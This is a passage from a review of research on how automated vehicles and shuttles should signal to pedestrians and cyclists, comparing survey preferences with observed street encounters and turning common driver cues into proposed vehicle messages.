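Respondents in all three cities agreed only on how a vehicle should signal that it is turning, and vehicles already have a light for that. The message that most needs a new signal is that the vehicle has detected someone. For this, respondents in La Rochelle and Trikala preferred sound, while those in Lausanne preferred light.

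Respondents in La Rochelle strongly preferred sound for both the detection and starting messages. Trikala's preference for sound was slight, with *p*-values of about 0.04 for detection and 0.02 for starting despite 315 respondents. Lausanne's preference for light for detection was also weak, with a *p*-value of about 0.02. The cities seem to differ over detection, but mainly because of La Rochelle, and one French city's answers are too little to infer a national preference.

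The disagreement is a poor reason to give each city its own signal. Visitors would misread it, and manufacturers would have to build several versions of the same vehicle. People have learned what a turn signal means, although nobody asked whether they preferred a flashing amber lamp. A standard signal can likewise succeed without being everyone's first choice if people notice it and learn it quickly, but a preference survey measures neither. The answers do suggest that a standard that uses only light would disappoint many people, and it would also exclude those who cannot see it.

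If a shuttle also beeps to tell people it has detected them, the beep does not show whom it is for, much like a driver's wave in a busy square. In a crowd, the shuttle detects people constantly. Respondents chose a modality for a message to themselves and did not have to consider twenty other people receiving it.

Later studies also disagree about modality. The participants of Cumbal and colleagues ranked seven components, again with 1 as the best rank:

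- LED lights and symbols both averaged 3.28
- text averaged 3.52
- projections averaged 3.97
- speech averaged 4.25
- other sounds averaged 4.76
- human-like features averaged 4.90

Sound did much worse here than in La Rochelle, possibly because people here were looking at pictures of each option on a computer, while people in La Rochelle had shared streets with a nearly silent electric vehicle.

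*Enhancing Shuttle–Pedestrian Communication* (2025) reports a virtual-reality study in Linköping, Sweden, where automated shuttles had run on a university campus for several years. Four designs were judged by 28 people, half of them familiar with the shuttles. Text had the highest average rating for overall impression, 4.56 out of 5, followed by an auditory alert (4.11), a pair of cartoon eyes (3.15) and a purple light projected onto the ground (3.07). Of the 27 people who said which designs they wanted on a real shuttle, 26 wanted the text and 15 wanted the sound.

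The preference for text in the Swedish study appears to contradict Merat and colleagues, whose respondents generally preferred lights and beeps to text and speech. But each Swedish design conveyed a different message. The text gave the shuttle's destination and a countdown to its departure from a stop, much as an ordinary bus display does. The sound grew louder as someone came too close, the purple light marked the area that the sensors monitored, and the eyes turned sad when a cyclist passed too near. Participants who preferred the text may have found a departure time more useful than the other messages. The result is good evidence for a bus display at a stop, but it provides little evidence about whether text suits a message such as "I have detected you". To compare modalities, researchers need to present the same message in each one.

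### Pedestrians and cyclists

Merat and colleagues analysed pedestrians and cyclists together, whereas *Factors influencing the perception of safety for pedestrians and cyclists through interactions* analysed them separately. Its British and Australian respondents answered an online questionnaire with images of AVs in shared spaces, rating how willing they were to cross and how secure and relaxed they felt. The researchers estimated what influenced all three ratings together, because a person who feels secure is also more likely to feel relaxed and to cross.

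Accounts of the result conflict. According to Lee and Domeyer's editorial, an eHMI raised all three measures for pedestrians but only the sense of security for cyclists. The study's abstract reports gains on all three for both groups. The abstract probably included two gains for cyclists that were not statistically significant, while the editorial left them out. The abstract also lists male pedestrians among those who felt less safe and less willing to cross, but according to the editorial, men felt more positive than women. Both report that younger people, regular cyclists and Australians gave more favourable answers.

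In both accounts, pedestrians gained on every measure and cyclists at least felt more secure. If the narrower account is right, the cyclists' result is quite plausible. A cyclist may feel safer around an AV with a lit sign but still not want to ride in front of it, because stopping and starting again takes more effort on a bicycle than on foot. The questionnaire did not test that explanation, and an image cannot reproduce the few seconds in which a moving cyclist would have to read the sign.

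In a more recent experiment, *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) found little difference between pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. They had 40 people take these roles in virtual-reality scenes, using a stationary bicycle and a wind machine for cycling. In half the conditions, the AV had a cyan light band on all four sides, which pulsed slowly to signal that the vehicle would yield. With the light band, participants felt safer, trusted the AV more, found the system more useful and reported less mental effort. The effect depended on other conditions only for perceived usability, and Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve all three groups.

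That conclusion goes a little beyond the data. With 40 participants, a modest difference between roles could easily fail to reach significance. The same people played every role, so the cycling results do not come from a sample of regular cyclists. The scenes also took place on roads with lanes, and the cyclist had the right of way over an AV turning across the cycle path, so there was much less to negotiate than in a shared space. Even so, the experiment gives designers some reason to start with one signal visible from every side and add a separate one for cyclists only if tests show they need it.

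### Looking for the person on board

At first, many AVs will have someone in the driver's seat. Sahaï and colleagues asked whether people would still seek eye contact with that person, and whether an eHMI would make them seek it less. Their three online experiments involved 462 pedestrians, 279 cyclists and 202 kick-scooter users, all French-speaking. Respondents imagined waiting to cross one lane at a crosswalk without traffic lights while a car approached.

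Each respondent judged four versions of the encounter. The person in the car was driving an ordinary car, driving an AV, sitting in a self-driving AV and watching the road, or sitting in one and not watching. Each respondent also saw only one of five eHMI conditions:

- no eHMI
- a screen showing the car's speed
- a screen that smiled when the car was yielding
- a phone app that vibrated when the car was yielding
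- a screen with the text "you can cross" or "you cannot cross"

They then rated, from "never" to "always", how often they would seek eye contact to show that they wanted to cross, and how often they would make sure they had it before deciding to cross.

The activity of the person in the car mattered most. In all three experiments, respondents would generally seek eye contact least when that person was neither driving nor watching the road. Pedestrians would also seek it less from a passenger who was watching the road than from a driver. People therefore seem to understand that a passenger's look is less useful to them than a driver's. However, scooter users under 20, the youngest group, would check for eye contact about as often whatever the person was doing when they were deciding whether to cross. They may therefore be the most likely to trust a look from someone who has no control over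 the car.

The eHMI made no significant overall difference for pedestrians or cyclists. It did for scooter users, but the effect varied with age. Before deciding to cross, scooter users under 20 would check for eye contact less often with the text or the phone app than with no eHMI. For those aged 20 to 24 and those aged 35 or over, the speed screen had this effect instead. According to the paper's summary, the app and the text also worked for those aged 25 to 34, but the comparisons it lists for that group are with the smile and the speed screen rather than the condition without an eHMI. The 202 participants were divided among five eHMI conditions and four age groups, with about ten people in each combination, so such an irregular pattern may be partly due to chance.

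Less looking may not be an improvement, either. Sahaï and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on a "you can cross" message when the car does not give way. They see more promise in displaying the car's speed, which is accurate for everyone wherever they stand and leaves them to decide whether to cross. But people around the shuttles valued speed least of all the messages. A shuttle at 10 km/h is too slow for its speed to be worth displaying, while a car approaching a crosswalk may be fast enough.

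### Using ratings in a design

Ratings are most useful for narrowing a long list of signals. In Linköping, the test leader explained the purpose of each design just before participants saw it, yet only six of 27 found the purple light easy to understand. A designer can reasonably drop or rework a signal that people cannot follow even after an explanation. Ratings are less useful for ranking the messages that remain, because each shuttle respondent could call all five important without having to choose between them, whereas on a real vehicle each added signal leaves people less attention for the others. Asking people which message they would give up first would better reflect the choice a designer faces.

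Answers may also change as people get used to the vehicles. In the London trial of shuttle pods, TRL, a British transport research organisation, found that 43% of people surveyed beforehand were positive about AVs, compared with 84% of those surveyed during the first trial. The share who were uncertain fell from 46% to 11%. The two surveys used separate samples, so some of the change may reflect who answered. In Linköping, people with more experience of the shuttles tended to rate the auditory alert slightly lower. A signal that reassures newcomers may annoy people who pass the shuttle every day, and a survey during a short demonstration will mostly reach newcomers.

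A preference for a signal also doesn't show that the signal changes what people do. Merat, Lee and colleagues describe a virtual-reality experiment in which participants rated risk and control differently depending on whether the approaching vehicle had an attentive driver, a distracted driver or none, but crossed in much the same way each time. In their tests of eHMIs, people began to cross sooner when the vehicle had a signal. They preferred animations and symbols to static images, but the design made little difference to how soon they set off. Preference is a sensible way to choose between signals that work equally well.

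## Comparing what people say with what they do in traffic

Surveys show which cues people name. To find out which cues people use, researchers watch or film encounters on the street. The two methods give quite different results. Drivers and pedestrians both ranked hand gestures first in the survey by Li and colleagues, but in two field studies drivers gestured in only 4% and 12% of the encounters in which observers could see their hands.

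### Recording an encounter

Madigan, Lee and Merat (2021), in *Validating a methodology for understanding pedestrian*, describe a procedure that researchers at the University of Leeds developed with European partners. Two observers stand far enough away not to influence anyone. They pick a pedestrian and an approaching vehicle whose paths are likely to meet. One observer watches the pedestrian and the other watches the driver and vehicle, and both say aloud what they see so that they can agree on the order of events. Afterwards they fill in one form together, which covers:

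- the approach, until the pedestrian reaches the edge of the road: whether each party slows, stops or keeps pace, where each looks, and any hand movement or vehicle signal
- the crossing, until one party has passed the other: the same items again
- the background: weather, the pedestrian's apparent age and sex, any companions, and distractions such as a phone
- a sketch of where each party was and which way they went.

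Observers choose the pair in advance because they would count far too many waves if they started recording when a wave caught their attention.

Researchers also need to record the order of events. Suppose a car slows, its driver waves, the pedestrian crosses, and the pedestrian then raises a hand. A tally would show two gestures and a yielding car. The sequence shows that the car was slowing before the driver waved, and that the pedestrian's gesture was probably thanks and did not affect who went first.

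The form has separate boxes for "none" and "not observable" because reflections often hide a driver's hands. Observers would otherwise count every hidden hand as one that did not move.

In a shared space, there may be no kerb to mark the end of the approach, so observers could use a fixed distance from the vehicle's path instead. They should also note where the pedestrian is standing and whether the pedestrian or the vehicle moves sideways, since people there can go around a vehicle as well as in front of it.

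Madigan, Lee and Merat compared field notes with video by having two people code 50 of the same encounters from footage shot from a nearby roof. The field observers recorded more about where people were looking and more often judged whom a car was slowing for. The video coders could pause and rewind, which helps in working out the order and timing of events, but the picture may have been too poor to show small changes in a pedestrian's speed.

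| Method | Good for | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Field observers | Faces, small gestures, direction of looks | Exact timing, rush hours, encounters they did not predict |
| Fixed camera | Order of events, speeds, distances | Drivers' heads and hands, small gestures far away |
| Camera on the vehicle | Rare events over many hours | The vehicle's own driver, anyone outside the frame |

The field observers and video coders agreed on 82% of the boxes, above the team's minimum of 70%, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The figure treats a box that both left blank as agreement, and both left most boxes blank. Field observers ticked about 19% of the boxes and video coders about 16%, so random ticking at those rates would give agreement of

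(0.19 × 0.16) + (0.81 × 0.84) = 0.71,

or 71%, which already passes the minimum. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it comes to roughly (0.82 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.38, which is modest. Anyone who uses the form should report kappa for each item, because poor agreement about gestures matters much more than poor agreement about the weather.

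### Gestures, looks and signals in a Leeds car park

Uttley, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Road user interactions in a shared space setting*, used a version of this procedure in the car park of Leeds railway station. Drivers and pedestrians there settle priority among themselves at low speed, generally below 25 km/h, as they do in shared spaces, although the car park was not designed as one. In eight two-hour sessions in December 2017, observers recorded 66 encounters between a pedestrian and a driver and 124 between two drivers. The pedestrian encounters lasted eight seconds on average.

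| What observers saw | Pedestrian and driver | Two drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moved a hand | 17% of 66 | – |
| Driver moved a hand | 6 of 52 (12%) | 10 of 105 (10%) |
| Pedestrian looked towards the driver or vehicle | 43 of 66 (65%) | – |
| Driver turned to look towards the other person | 42 of 52 (81%) | 55 of 104 (53%) |
| Vehicle signal, such as turn signal, headlights or horn | 11% of 66 | 33% of 124 |

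For encounters with two drivers, each figure counts those in which at least one driver showed the behaviour. The totals vary because observers could not always see inside the cars.

Hand movements mostly meant thanks or showed who should go first. Observers could not see the driver's hands or head in 14 of the 66 pedestrian encounters, and drivers gestured in 6 of the other 52 (12%). Even if all 14 unseen drivers had waved, the total would be 20 of 66 (30%), so hidden hands cannot explain why gestures were uncommon. The sample is small, though, and the 12% is compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 23%.

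Pedestrians went first in 65% of their encounters with drivers and drivers in 20%, while in the rest neither had to give way. Of the 18 groups of pedestrians, 15 went first and none gave way, whereas 13 of the 48 people walking alone gave way.

A pedestrian's look did not predict who went first. Pedestrians took priority in 29 of the 43 encounters in which they looked towards the driver and in 14 of the 23 in which they did not, which is 67% against 61%. But looking was related to how the driver behaved:

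| Pedestrian | Driver kept speed | Driver slowed without stopping | Driver stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked | 15 | 12 | 16 |
| Did not look | 4 | 15 | 4 |

Uttley and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian's look prompts the driver to decide clearly whether to stop or carry on, while a driver who gets no look slows down because the pedestrian may not have noticed the car. That is plausible, but a pedestrian may also look up because a car has stopped or is not slowing, and the published tables do not show which came first. The observers also did not record how close the pedestrian was to the car's path, which could affect both the look and the braking.

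Encounters between drivers offer some evidence that vehicle signals help. Most of these signals were turn signals; drivers flashed their headlights in only three encounters and used the horn in one. When a driver signalled, the other driver kept the same speed in 16 of 45 cases (36%), compared with 111 of 203 (55%) without a signal. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.054), and the test assumes that the two drivers in each encounter are independent. Signalling was also associated with taking priority, but a driver who signals is often already turning into a parking space, so the turn itself may have made the other driver wait.

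The finding that drivers who looked at the other driver tended to go first is less reliable. Observers could see both drivers' heads in 104 encounters and saw a driver look at the other in 55, which leaves 49 with no observed look. The published table lists 69, apparently because it also counts the 20 encounters in which a driver's head was hidden.

### Busier roads in three countries

*Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today’s traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) is a larger study of ordinary roads by many of the same researchers. It covers 701 recorded encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six places in Leeds, Munich and Athens. All six had a speed limit of about 50 km/h and no traffic lights at the crossing point, and one had a zebra crossing.

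Explicit cues were even rarer than in the car park. No driver used the horn, and two flashed their headlights. Drivers gestured in 4% of the encounters in which observers could see the driver's hands (19 of 475). About 6% of pedestrians gestured, but 89% looked towards the approaching vehicle.

These figures leave out some of the cues in the survey by Li and colleagues. The published counts of vehicle signals cover only the horn and headlights, so they don't show how often drivers used the turn signal, which cyclists ranked first. The observation form has no separate box for a driver's nod, which pedestrians ranked second. In almost a third of the encounters, observers could not see the driver's hands. The study supports the conclusion that drivers on such roads rarely wave, flash their headlights or honk, but it doesn't show that they rarely give explicit cues of any kind.

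Some of the pedestrians (67 in Leeds, 63 in Athens and 14 in Munich) then answered questions about the crossing they had just made. They ticked the information they had used to decide that it was safe, from a list of seven kinds from the vehicle and a list of five from the driver. Because the lists differed in length, Lee and colleagues compared the share of each that a person ticked. In Leeds and Athens, people ticked a significantly larger share of the vehicle list than of the driver list. There was no clear difference in Munich, but 14 people are too few to show whether one exists.

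About half of the respondents in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. Across the three cities, 27% reported that the driver had returned their eye contact. A few people in Leeds mentioned listening to the traffic, a cue that was on neither list.

This is the best evidence that pedestrians rely on movement, since they were describing a crossing they had just made. But the list of vehicle cues included flashing lights and turn signals as well as speed, distance, braking and path. A higher score for the vehicle therefore means that people looked at the car more than at its driver, but it is only partial evidence that they preferred implicit cues to explicit ones.

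### Longer recordings

Field observers record mostly routine encounters, because unusual ones seldom happen while they are watching. A camera that stays on a vehicle for months is more likely to record the unusual ones. Wang, Hespanhol and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space*, analysed video from 52 drives on and near the University of Sydney campus over 14 months, including about 5.6 hours in two pedestrian areas and an underground car park. A person drove the small electric vehicle at about 7.6 km/h.

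Pedestrians changed their path in 36% of 304 recorded reactions, moved out of the way while standing in 13%, and stopped to let the vehicle pass in 7%. They gazed at the vehicle in 42%, probably because it looked like a golf cart covered in sensors. They smiled in 9%, but only three pedestrians nodded and two gestured for the vehicle to go first.

The low number of gestures should be interpreted with some caution. The driver deliberately avoided the horn and direct communication, so pedestrians had few signals to answer. The cameras faced outwards, so they could not record what the driver did. The researchers also coded an encounter only when somebody reacted, which left out people who simply walked on.

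The more useful results are the rare cases in which movement was not enough. In one, a wheelchair user and two helpers were standing in a narrow entrance, unaware of the vehicle behind them. It waited two and a half minutes, until a passer-by noticed and asked them to move. In another, six people were playing with a ball across the vehicle's path. One gestured to the others to stop, cleared a way through and waved the vehicle on. Pedestrians also alerted companions to the vehicle in 25 encounters. In a shared space, then, pedestrians can pass a message on to each other, and a vehicle that only waits may be delayed for a long time.

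In a US study summarised by Lee and Domeyer, Pipkorn and colleagues (2025) found that drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues in 60% of encounters, which seems at first to contradict these low counts of explicit cues. They used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that divides each encounter into stages based on patterns in people's behaviour. The exchange usually came at the beginning, and later only one of the two was still sending cues.

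The difference comes largely from how communication is defined. Pipkorn and colleagues included movement and gaze as well as waving. By that definition, if a pedestrian slows and looks at a car that is also slowing, the pedestrian and the driver have both communicated without waving. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure how often drivers wave, but it does show that encounters often involve an exchange. Two-way communication while moving was least common at zebra crossings and stop signs, where a rule largely determines who goes first. If this pattern holds elsewhere, such communication should be more common in shared spaces.

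### Encounters with real shuttles

Cameras on the driverless shuttles in La Rochelle and Trikala recorded about 23 hours of video during the trials where Merat and colleagues later questioned people. In *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues (2019) sorted 516 encounters into five types.

| What the other road user did | Trikala | La Rochelle |
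|---|---|---|
| Crossed ahead of the shuttle | 125 | 61 |
| Passed alongside it | 85 | 140 |
| Changed path | 36 | 27 |
| Stopped to let it go | 22 | 15 |
| "Tested" it, for example by jumping in front | 3 | 2 |

The scheme has no category for gestures, and the cameras saved only two or three frames a second, so the videos cannot show whether people waved at the shuttles. They do show that street layout affects how people move. People passed close alongside the shuttles more often where the route was narrow. In Trikala, they changed path more often than expected on the ordinary parts of the route, and in La Rochelle there was a similar tendency where the road was wide.

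The coders also found 14 near misses. In ten of them, the time to collision (how long until the two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction) fell below one second. The paper's discussion gives a rate of roughly one near miss every three hours, but 14 in 23 hours is about one every hour and 40 minutes.

Five of the nine near misses in Trikala happened at pedestrian crossings. In one of these, the shuttle did not appear to stop completely. Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues suggest that people took its low speed as a sign that it would give way, as they would with an ordinary car. But pedestrians also stopped for the shuttle nine times at Trikala's zebra crossings, when three would be expected if layout made no difference. So some people trusted the shuttle to yield and others did not, probably because it moved slowly whether or not it was going to stop.

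*Pedestrians perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing* reports how pedestrians behaved around driverless pods in a London trial, where reflections hid the faces of those on board. Lynn Hulse's team watched 66 people cross a pod's path and 264 pass or be passed by one. The pods travelled at about 9 mph.

Nobody who crossed tried to communicate with the pod. Of these people, 48% crossed in front of it, 41% walked behind it, and only 11% waited for it to pass. When a pod approached people head-on, 95% moved aside, compared with 73% when it came from behind. In all the passing encounters, the observers saw only two attempts at explicit communication. One man refused to let a pod pass, then swore and gestured at it. Another pressed his face to the door and gestured happily at something inside.

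People may not have gestured because they saw nobody to gesture to, so we can infer little from this about encounters with human drivers. But people can evidently get past a slow, predictable vehicle without exchanging signals. However, moving aside means giving up space. Before the pods arrived, more than half of the people on this stretch walked in the middle or spread across it.

Hulse's survey and observations also differ on risk. The survey respondents thought pedestrians would face about the same risk from AVs as from ordinary vehicles. Yet about half of the people who crossed in front of a pod did so when it was ten metres away or less. The two groups were different people, so this doesn't show that anyone acted against their own opinion, but it is another reason not to predict behaviour from ratings.

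### Why surveys and observations disagree

Surveys and observations disagree mostly about gestures. They agree fairly well about looking if respondents who tick "eye contact" mean that they watch where the driver's head is pointing, as the video from Seven Dials suggests. In the car park, four in five drivers visibly turned towards the pedestrian, although observers could rarely tell whether the two made eye contact.

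The gap over gestures arises partly because the studies asked different questions. Li and colleagues asked how people expect a driver to convey information, which brings deliberate signals to mind. Lee and colleagues asked what people had used to decide that it was safe to cross, and speed and distance are obvious answers. The same person could honestly answer "a wave" to the first question and "the car was far away" to the second.

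The answer options probably widened the gap. The earlier survey offered seven explicit cues and a single box for everything about the vehicle's movement. The questionnaire given after the crossings had separate boxes for speed, distance, braking and path. Splitting a cue into several boxes makes people more likely to think of it. An experiment could measure this effect by randomly assigning each half of a sample to one of the two lists, with the same question and scene.

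Memory may also affect what people report. They have little reason to remember a car that slowed down in good time, but they may remember a driver who waved them through a blocked junction. The pedestrians who answered straight after crossing did report relying less on the driver, which fits this explanation. But they had also crossed faster roads and answered a different question, so memory may not account for the difference. Asking the same pedestrians again a month later would isolate its effect.

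Sites differ, and the closest comparison is in Leeds, where observers used similar methods in the same season at a station car park and a road intersection. Pedestrians gestured in 17% of encounters in the car park and 4% at the intersection, while drivers gestured in 12% and 2%. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Uttley and colleagues point out that slow traffic leaves more time to make and notice a gesture, and that it is more often unclear in a car park who should go first. Low speed may therefore explain some of the difference between surveys about shared space and observations of ordinary roads. It cannot explain all of it, because pedestrians made no gesture in more than four in five car park encounters.

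The most important possibility for design is that people gesture mainly when movement has failed to settle who goes first. Several findings are consistent with this. In Sydney, bystanders and players stepped in when the vehicle was stuck. Lee and Domeyer report that recent studies find explicit cues become more frequent as road users get closer to each other. Lee and colleagues expect more explicit communication in deadlocks and at short distances, although they did not test this at their own sites.

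But none of these studies counts gestures separately for encounters where movement had already settled who would go first and encounters where it had not. Some gestures are also thanks, which people give after that is settled. Coders could test this directly in the recorded sequences by marking the moment when one party had clearly begun to yield, then comparing how often people gestured before and after it. They could also look at what people did when nobody yielded.

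The question, the options and the site together seem enough to explain most of the gap, while the role of memory is still a guess. It is reasonably well established that gestures are uncommon, but they may still be important, because a cue that drivers use in only one encounter out of ten may prevent that encounter from going wrong.

### Whether pedestrians see and need a driver's look

Road safety advice often tells pedestrians to make eye contact before they cross, as handbooks in California, Arizona and Alberta do. This assumes that pedestrians can see where a driver is looking, but observers' difficulty in judging eye contact gives some reason to doubt it. Lee and colleagues dropped their category for clear eye contact after the pilot because observers could not establish it with certainty. In the car park, observers were sure that the pedestrian had looked directly at the driver in only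 32% of encounters, and windscreens and the speed of the cars made looks between two drivers even harder to judge.

An observer at the side of the road has a different view from a pedestrian in front of the car, so these difficulties do not show how far away a pedestrian can make out a driver's eyes. A design team could measure this by asking people to stand at set distances from a parked car and report where its driver is looking, in bright sun, under cloud and at dusk. The team could then compare the results with the distance at which pedestrians at the same site decide to cross. If most pedestrians decide before they can see the driver's eyes, they cannot be relying on eye contact.

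Experiments with apparently driverless cars show that the person in the driver's seat can still influence pedestrians. Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues describe one by Lagström and Lundgren, who put a dummy steering wheel in front of the passenger and hid the real one. Pedestrians were most uncomfortable, and less willing to cross, when the car's movement conflicted with the apparent driver's behaviour, for example when the car slowed down while the apparent driver seemed to be reading a newspaper. In an experiment by Rothenbücher and colleagues, the driver hid inside a costume that looked like a car seat. Pedestrians who met the car reported seeing no driver, but most encounters went smoothly as long as the car behaved predictably.

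An inattentive driver may be worse than no driver, because people can see a reason to doubt that the car is slowing for them. But the effect on crossing is not consistent. In the virtual-reality experiment that Merat, Lee and colleagues describe, the driver's attention made little difference to how people crossed.

Many people do not notice whether someone is driving. In a German study summarised by Lee and Domeyer, Harkin and colleagues used a disguised car at a junction with traffic lights, and only 18.7% of the pedestrians and cyclists correctly identified it as automated. If they relied heavily on drivers' glances, more of them would presumably have noticed that there was no driver. However, the traffic lights largely determined who had priority, so the figure could be higher in a shared space.

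A pedestrian's look can also influence a driver. Uttley and colleagues cite a field experiment by Guéguen and colleagues in which drivers were more likely to stop at a crossing for a pedestrian who stared at them. An AV can respond to such a look without artificial eyes if its sensors can detect which way a person's head is turned. It can also slow down, as human drivers do, when a person near its path has not looked.

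### Using the evidence in a design

A survey is most useful for finding out what people take a signal to mean. If nearly everyone reads an open hand as "you go first", a designer knows how people would read a similar symbol, even if drivers rarely make the gesture. But a high ranking in a survey does not justify showing the symbol in every encounter.

Field counts show how often drivers add an explicit cue. An AV that displayed a yielding message whenever it slowed would signal far more often than human drivers do. That could help people learn the signal, but in a busy square it would also produce a steady stream of messages, most of them about encounters that the vehicle's movement had already settled. Lee and colleagues see a limited need for explicit signals on faster urban roads, whereas Uttley and colleagues, who studied low-speed interactions in a car park, take the effect of vehicle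 signals as support for developing new ones. Both conclusions can be right for the places they describe, but the car park is closer to a shared space.

Immediately after crossing, pedestrians mention the vehicle's speed, distance and braking, so an AV must not obscure this information. If it slows late or creeps forward while displaying a friendly message, it removes the cue that most of them use. The near misses in Trikala illustrate the risk of a vehicle whose ordinary speed looks like yielding.

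Long recordings are best for finding the cases that need an explicit message. The people standing in the narrow entrance in Sydney needed to know that a vehicle was behind them and needed to get past, rather than to be invited to cross. Because they were facing away, they could learn this only from a sound or another person. Before deciding on any display, a designer could collect such cases and note who lacked information in each one and whether that person could have seen a light.

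A team that wants to study gestures should plan for many more encounters than the existing studies have. Observers in the Leeds car park saw six drivers gesture in 66 encounters. At that rate, collecting 50 gestures would take about 550 encounters. A signal can be valuable even if drivers rarely use it. No driver used the horn in 701 encounters on roads in three countries, but that is not a reason to build cars without horns.

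## Turning expected cues into messages and signals

A designer who knows which cues people expect still has to decide what an AV should send. To keep added signals to a minimum, the designer can work out what purpose each cue serves and add a signal only where the vehicle cannot already serve it.

### From cue to signal

The translation takes five steps:

1. Name the cue, such as a hand gesture.
2. Name what it does. A driver's cue can show that the driver has detected someone, show what the car will do, warn, offer priority or thank.
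3. Check whether the vehicle's lamps, horn or movement already do this for the person who needs it.
4. If they do not, write the missing message as a short sentence.
5. Choose a modality that can reach that person.

Whether an automated vehicle needs a new signal depends on who the information is for. According to the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the official British guidance, brake lights warn traffic behind that a driver is slowing down, so a cyclist following the car needs no new signal. A pedestrian in front still needs to know that the car is giving way. Pedestrians about to cross are usually looking at the car, so a forward-facing light can convey this.

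Designers should also check what an existing signal officially means before using it for something else. The Highway Code allows drivers to flash their headlights only to let others know they are there, and tells other road users never to assume that a flash is an invitation to proceed. If an AV flashed its headlights to give way, it would be using a signal that careful people have learned to distrust.

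The table applies the five steps to all eight cues. The messages and modalities in the last two columns are suggestions to test.

| Cue | What it does | What the vehicle already has | Message to add | Modality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand gesture | Offers priority, thanks | Slowing and stopping, which do not show whom the vehicle is stopping for | "I am giving way" | Light visible from every side |
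| Eye contact | Shows detection | Only slowing for the person | None at first | "Giving way" light covers most cases |
| Head nod | Shows detection, offers priority, thanks | Slowing and stopping | "I am giving way" | Same light |
| Turn signal | Shows intention to turn | Turn signal | None | Existing lamp |
| Car movement | Shows intention, offers priority | Movement, but no notice before a stationary vehicle starts | "I am about to set off" | Light and short sound |
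| Headlight flashing | Offers or claims priority | Headlights, which officially mean only "I am here" | None | None |
| Brake light | Shows slowing | Brake lights for people behind, movement for people in front | "I am giving way" | Same light, facing forwards |
| Horn | Warns | Horn | "I am waiting to pass", when people block the way | Quiet sound or speech |

The eight cues lead to only three new messages because hand gestures, nods and brake lights all leave the same information missing. Thanking has no separate signal because it happens after road users have settled who goes first.

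To tell people "I am waiting to pass", an AV needs a signal as mild as a driver calling through the window. In Britain, a driver must not sound the horn while stationary unless another road user poses a danger. The people who unknowingly blocked the car in Sydney posed no danger, so a British driver stuck behind them could have called out to them but not used the horn.

Eye contact is the hardest cue to replace. A detection light, which seems the obvious replacement, can mislead road users whom the vehicle has not detected. *Road Vehicles — Ergonomic aspects of external visual communication* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the example of a vehicle that signals that it has recognised a pedestrian. A motorcyclist sees the same signal and acts on it, although the vehicle has not recognised the motorcyclist.

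People may also need a detection signal less than an intention signal. Mahadevan and colleagues asked participants in a parking garage whether they would cross in front of an approaching AV with various interfaces. Rouchitsas and Alm (2019) report in *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication* that these participants rated information about the vehicle's intention as more important than acknowledgement of their presence. A "giving way" light conveys much of both, because a vehicle that gives way to someone has detected that person. It does not cover a vehicle that has detected someone but will go first, though a detection light could do harm in that case if the person took "I have seen you" to mean "I will stop".

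### The concept drawn by Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues translated their own survey findings differently, drawing one set of signals for a pedestrian and another for a cyclist who meets a car about to turn left. The interface stays dark when nobody is near. When the car detects someone and slows, a light comes on in the windscreen and the car projects a brake light onto the ground. The projected light is meant for everyone nearby and pulses to show that the car is slowing but has not yet stopped.

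If someone runs or rides into danger, the car shows a warning sign on the windscreen and sounds its horn. When it gives way, it shows a waving hand on the windscreen to mean "you go first". It shows a thumbs-up to thank a person who has been courteous to it. A light bar along the side of the car repeats the turn signal for the cyclist.

The signals appear in the windscreen where a driver would be, because people expect gestures to come from there. This placement is sensible, as Rouchitsas and Alm cite research in which pedestrians looked more readily at the driver's side of the windscreen, especially when the vehicle was close.

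Li and colleagues drew this concept but did not test it, so nobody knows yet whether people would notice or understand the signals. The waving hand closely follows the survey answers behind the concept, since gestures ranked highest for helping the other person decide. The warning matches only what people said as drivers, not the eye contact and car movement they expected as pedestrians and cyclists. The horn still makes sense for people looking the other way, but they cannot see the sign on the windscreen, so it adds little.

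The thumbs-up has a more serious problem, because it can also mean "all right, go ahead". The car would use it to thank someone for letting it go first, when it is about to move or already moving. A pedestrian who read it as "go ahead" would step in front of the car. Still, Li and colleagues argue that thanking people may strengthen mutual trust, and *From Passersby to Placemaking* (2026), a study of AV encounters in an urban shared space, cites work suggesting that positive social feedback could make AVs more acceptable.

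The drawings also contain no signal that the car is about to set off. Survey respondents mentioned "I will go" among the things a driver conveys, and people beside the shuttles rated this information almost as highly as any other. A car that has stopped and shown a waving hand needs a way to signal that the invitation has ended before it moves.

### Imitation, light, text and sound

Designers of turn signals and brake lights faced a similar choice of forms a century ago. ISO's *Road vehicles — Ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication* (2025) describes a 1909 American patent for hand-shaped light signals, which copied the gestures drivers then used to show where they were going. Mechanical arms on the side of the car followed in the 1910s, and by 1965 almost all new cars had flashing lamps. Some early brake lights displayed the word "STOP", and others switched between "SLOW"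 and "STOP".

Abstract lamps replaced the hands, arms and words, but they were not always easier to read. A 1952 study found that people reacted faster to the mechanical arms than to lamps at night. Flashing lamps work well today largely because every car has them and everyone has learned them. A new eHMI has neither advantage, so its designer must weigh how easily people understand a signal the first time against how well it works once they know it.

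Some interfaces imitate a driver with a hand, face or pair of eyes, because people already know what these cues mean. Rouchitsas and Alm describe Jaguar Land Rover headlights that act as eyes and seek out a pedestrian, and a display by the Swedish firm Semcon that shows a smile when the car is going to yield. When they wrote, nobody had published a controlled test of either.

The experiment by Mahadevan and colleagues gives some evidence. They compared four interfaces with a vehicle that had none:

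- a light strip and spoken messages on the vehicle
- a speaker on the vehicle and coloured lights on the street
- an animated face that turned its gaze to the pedestrian, with a phone that vibrated
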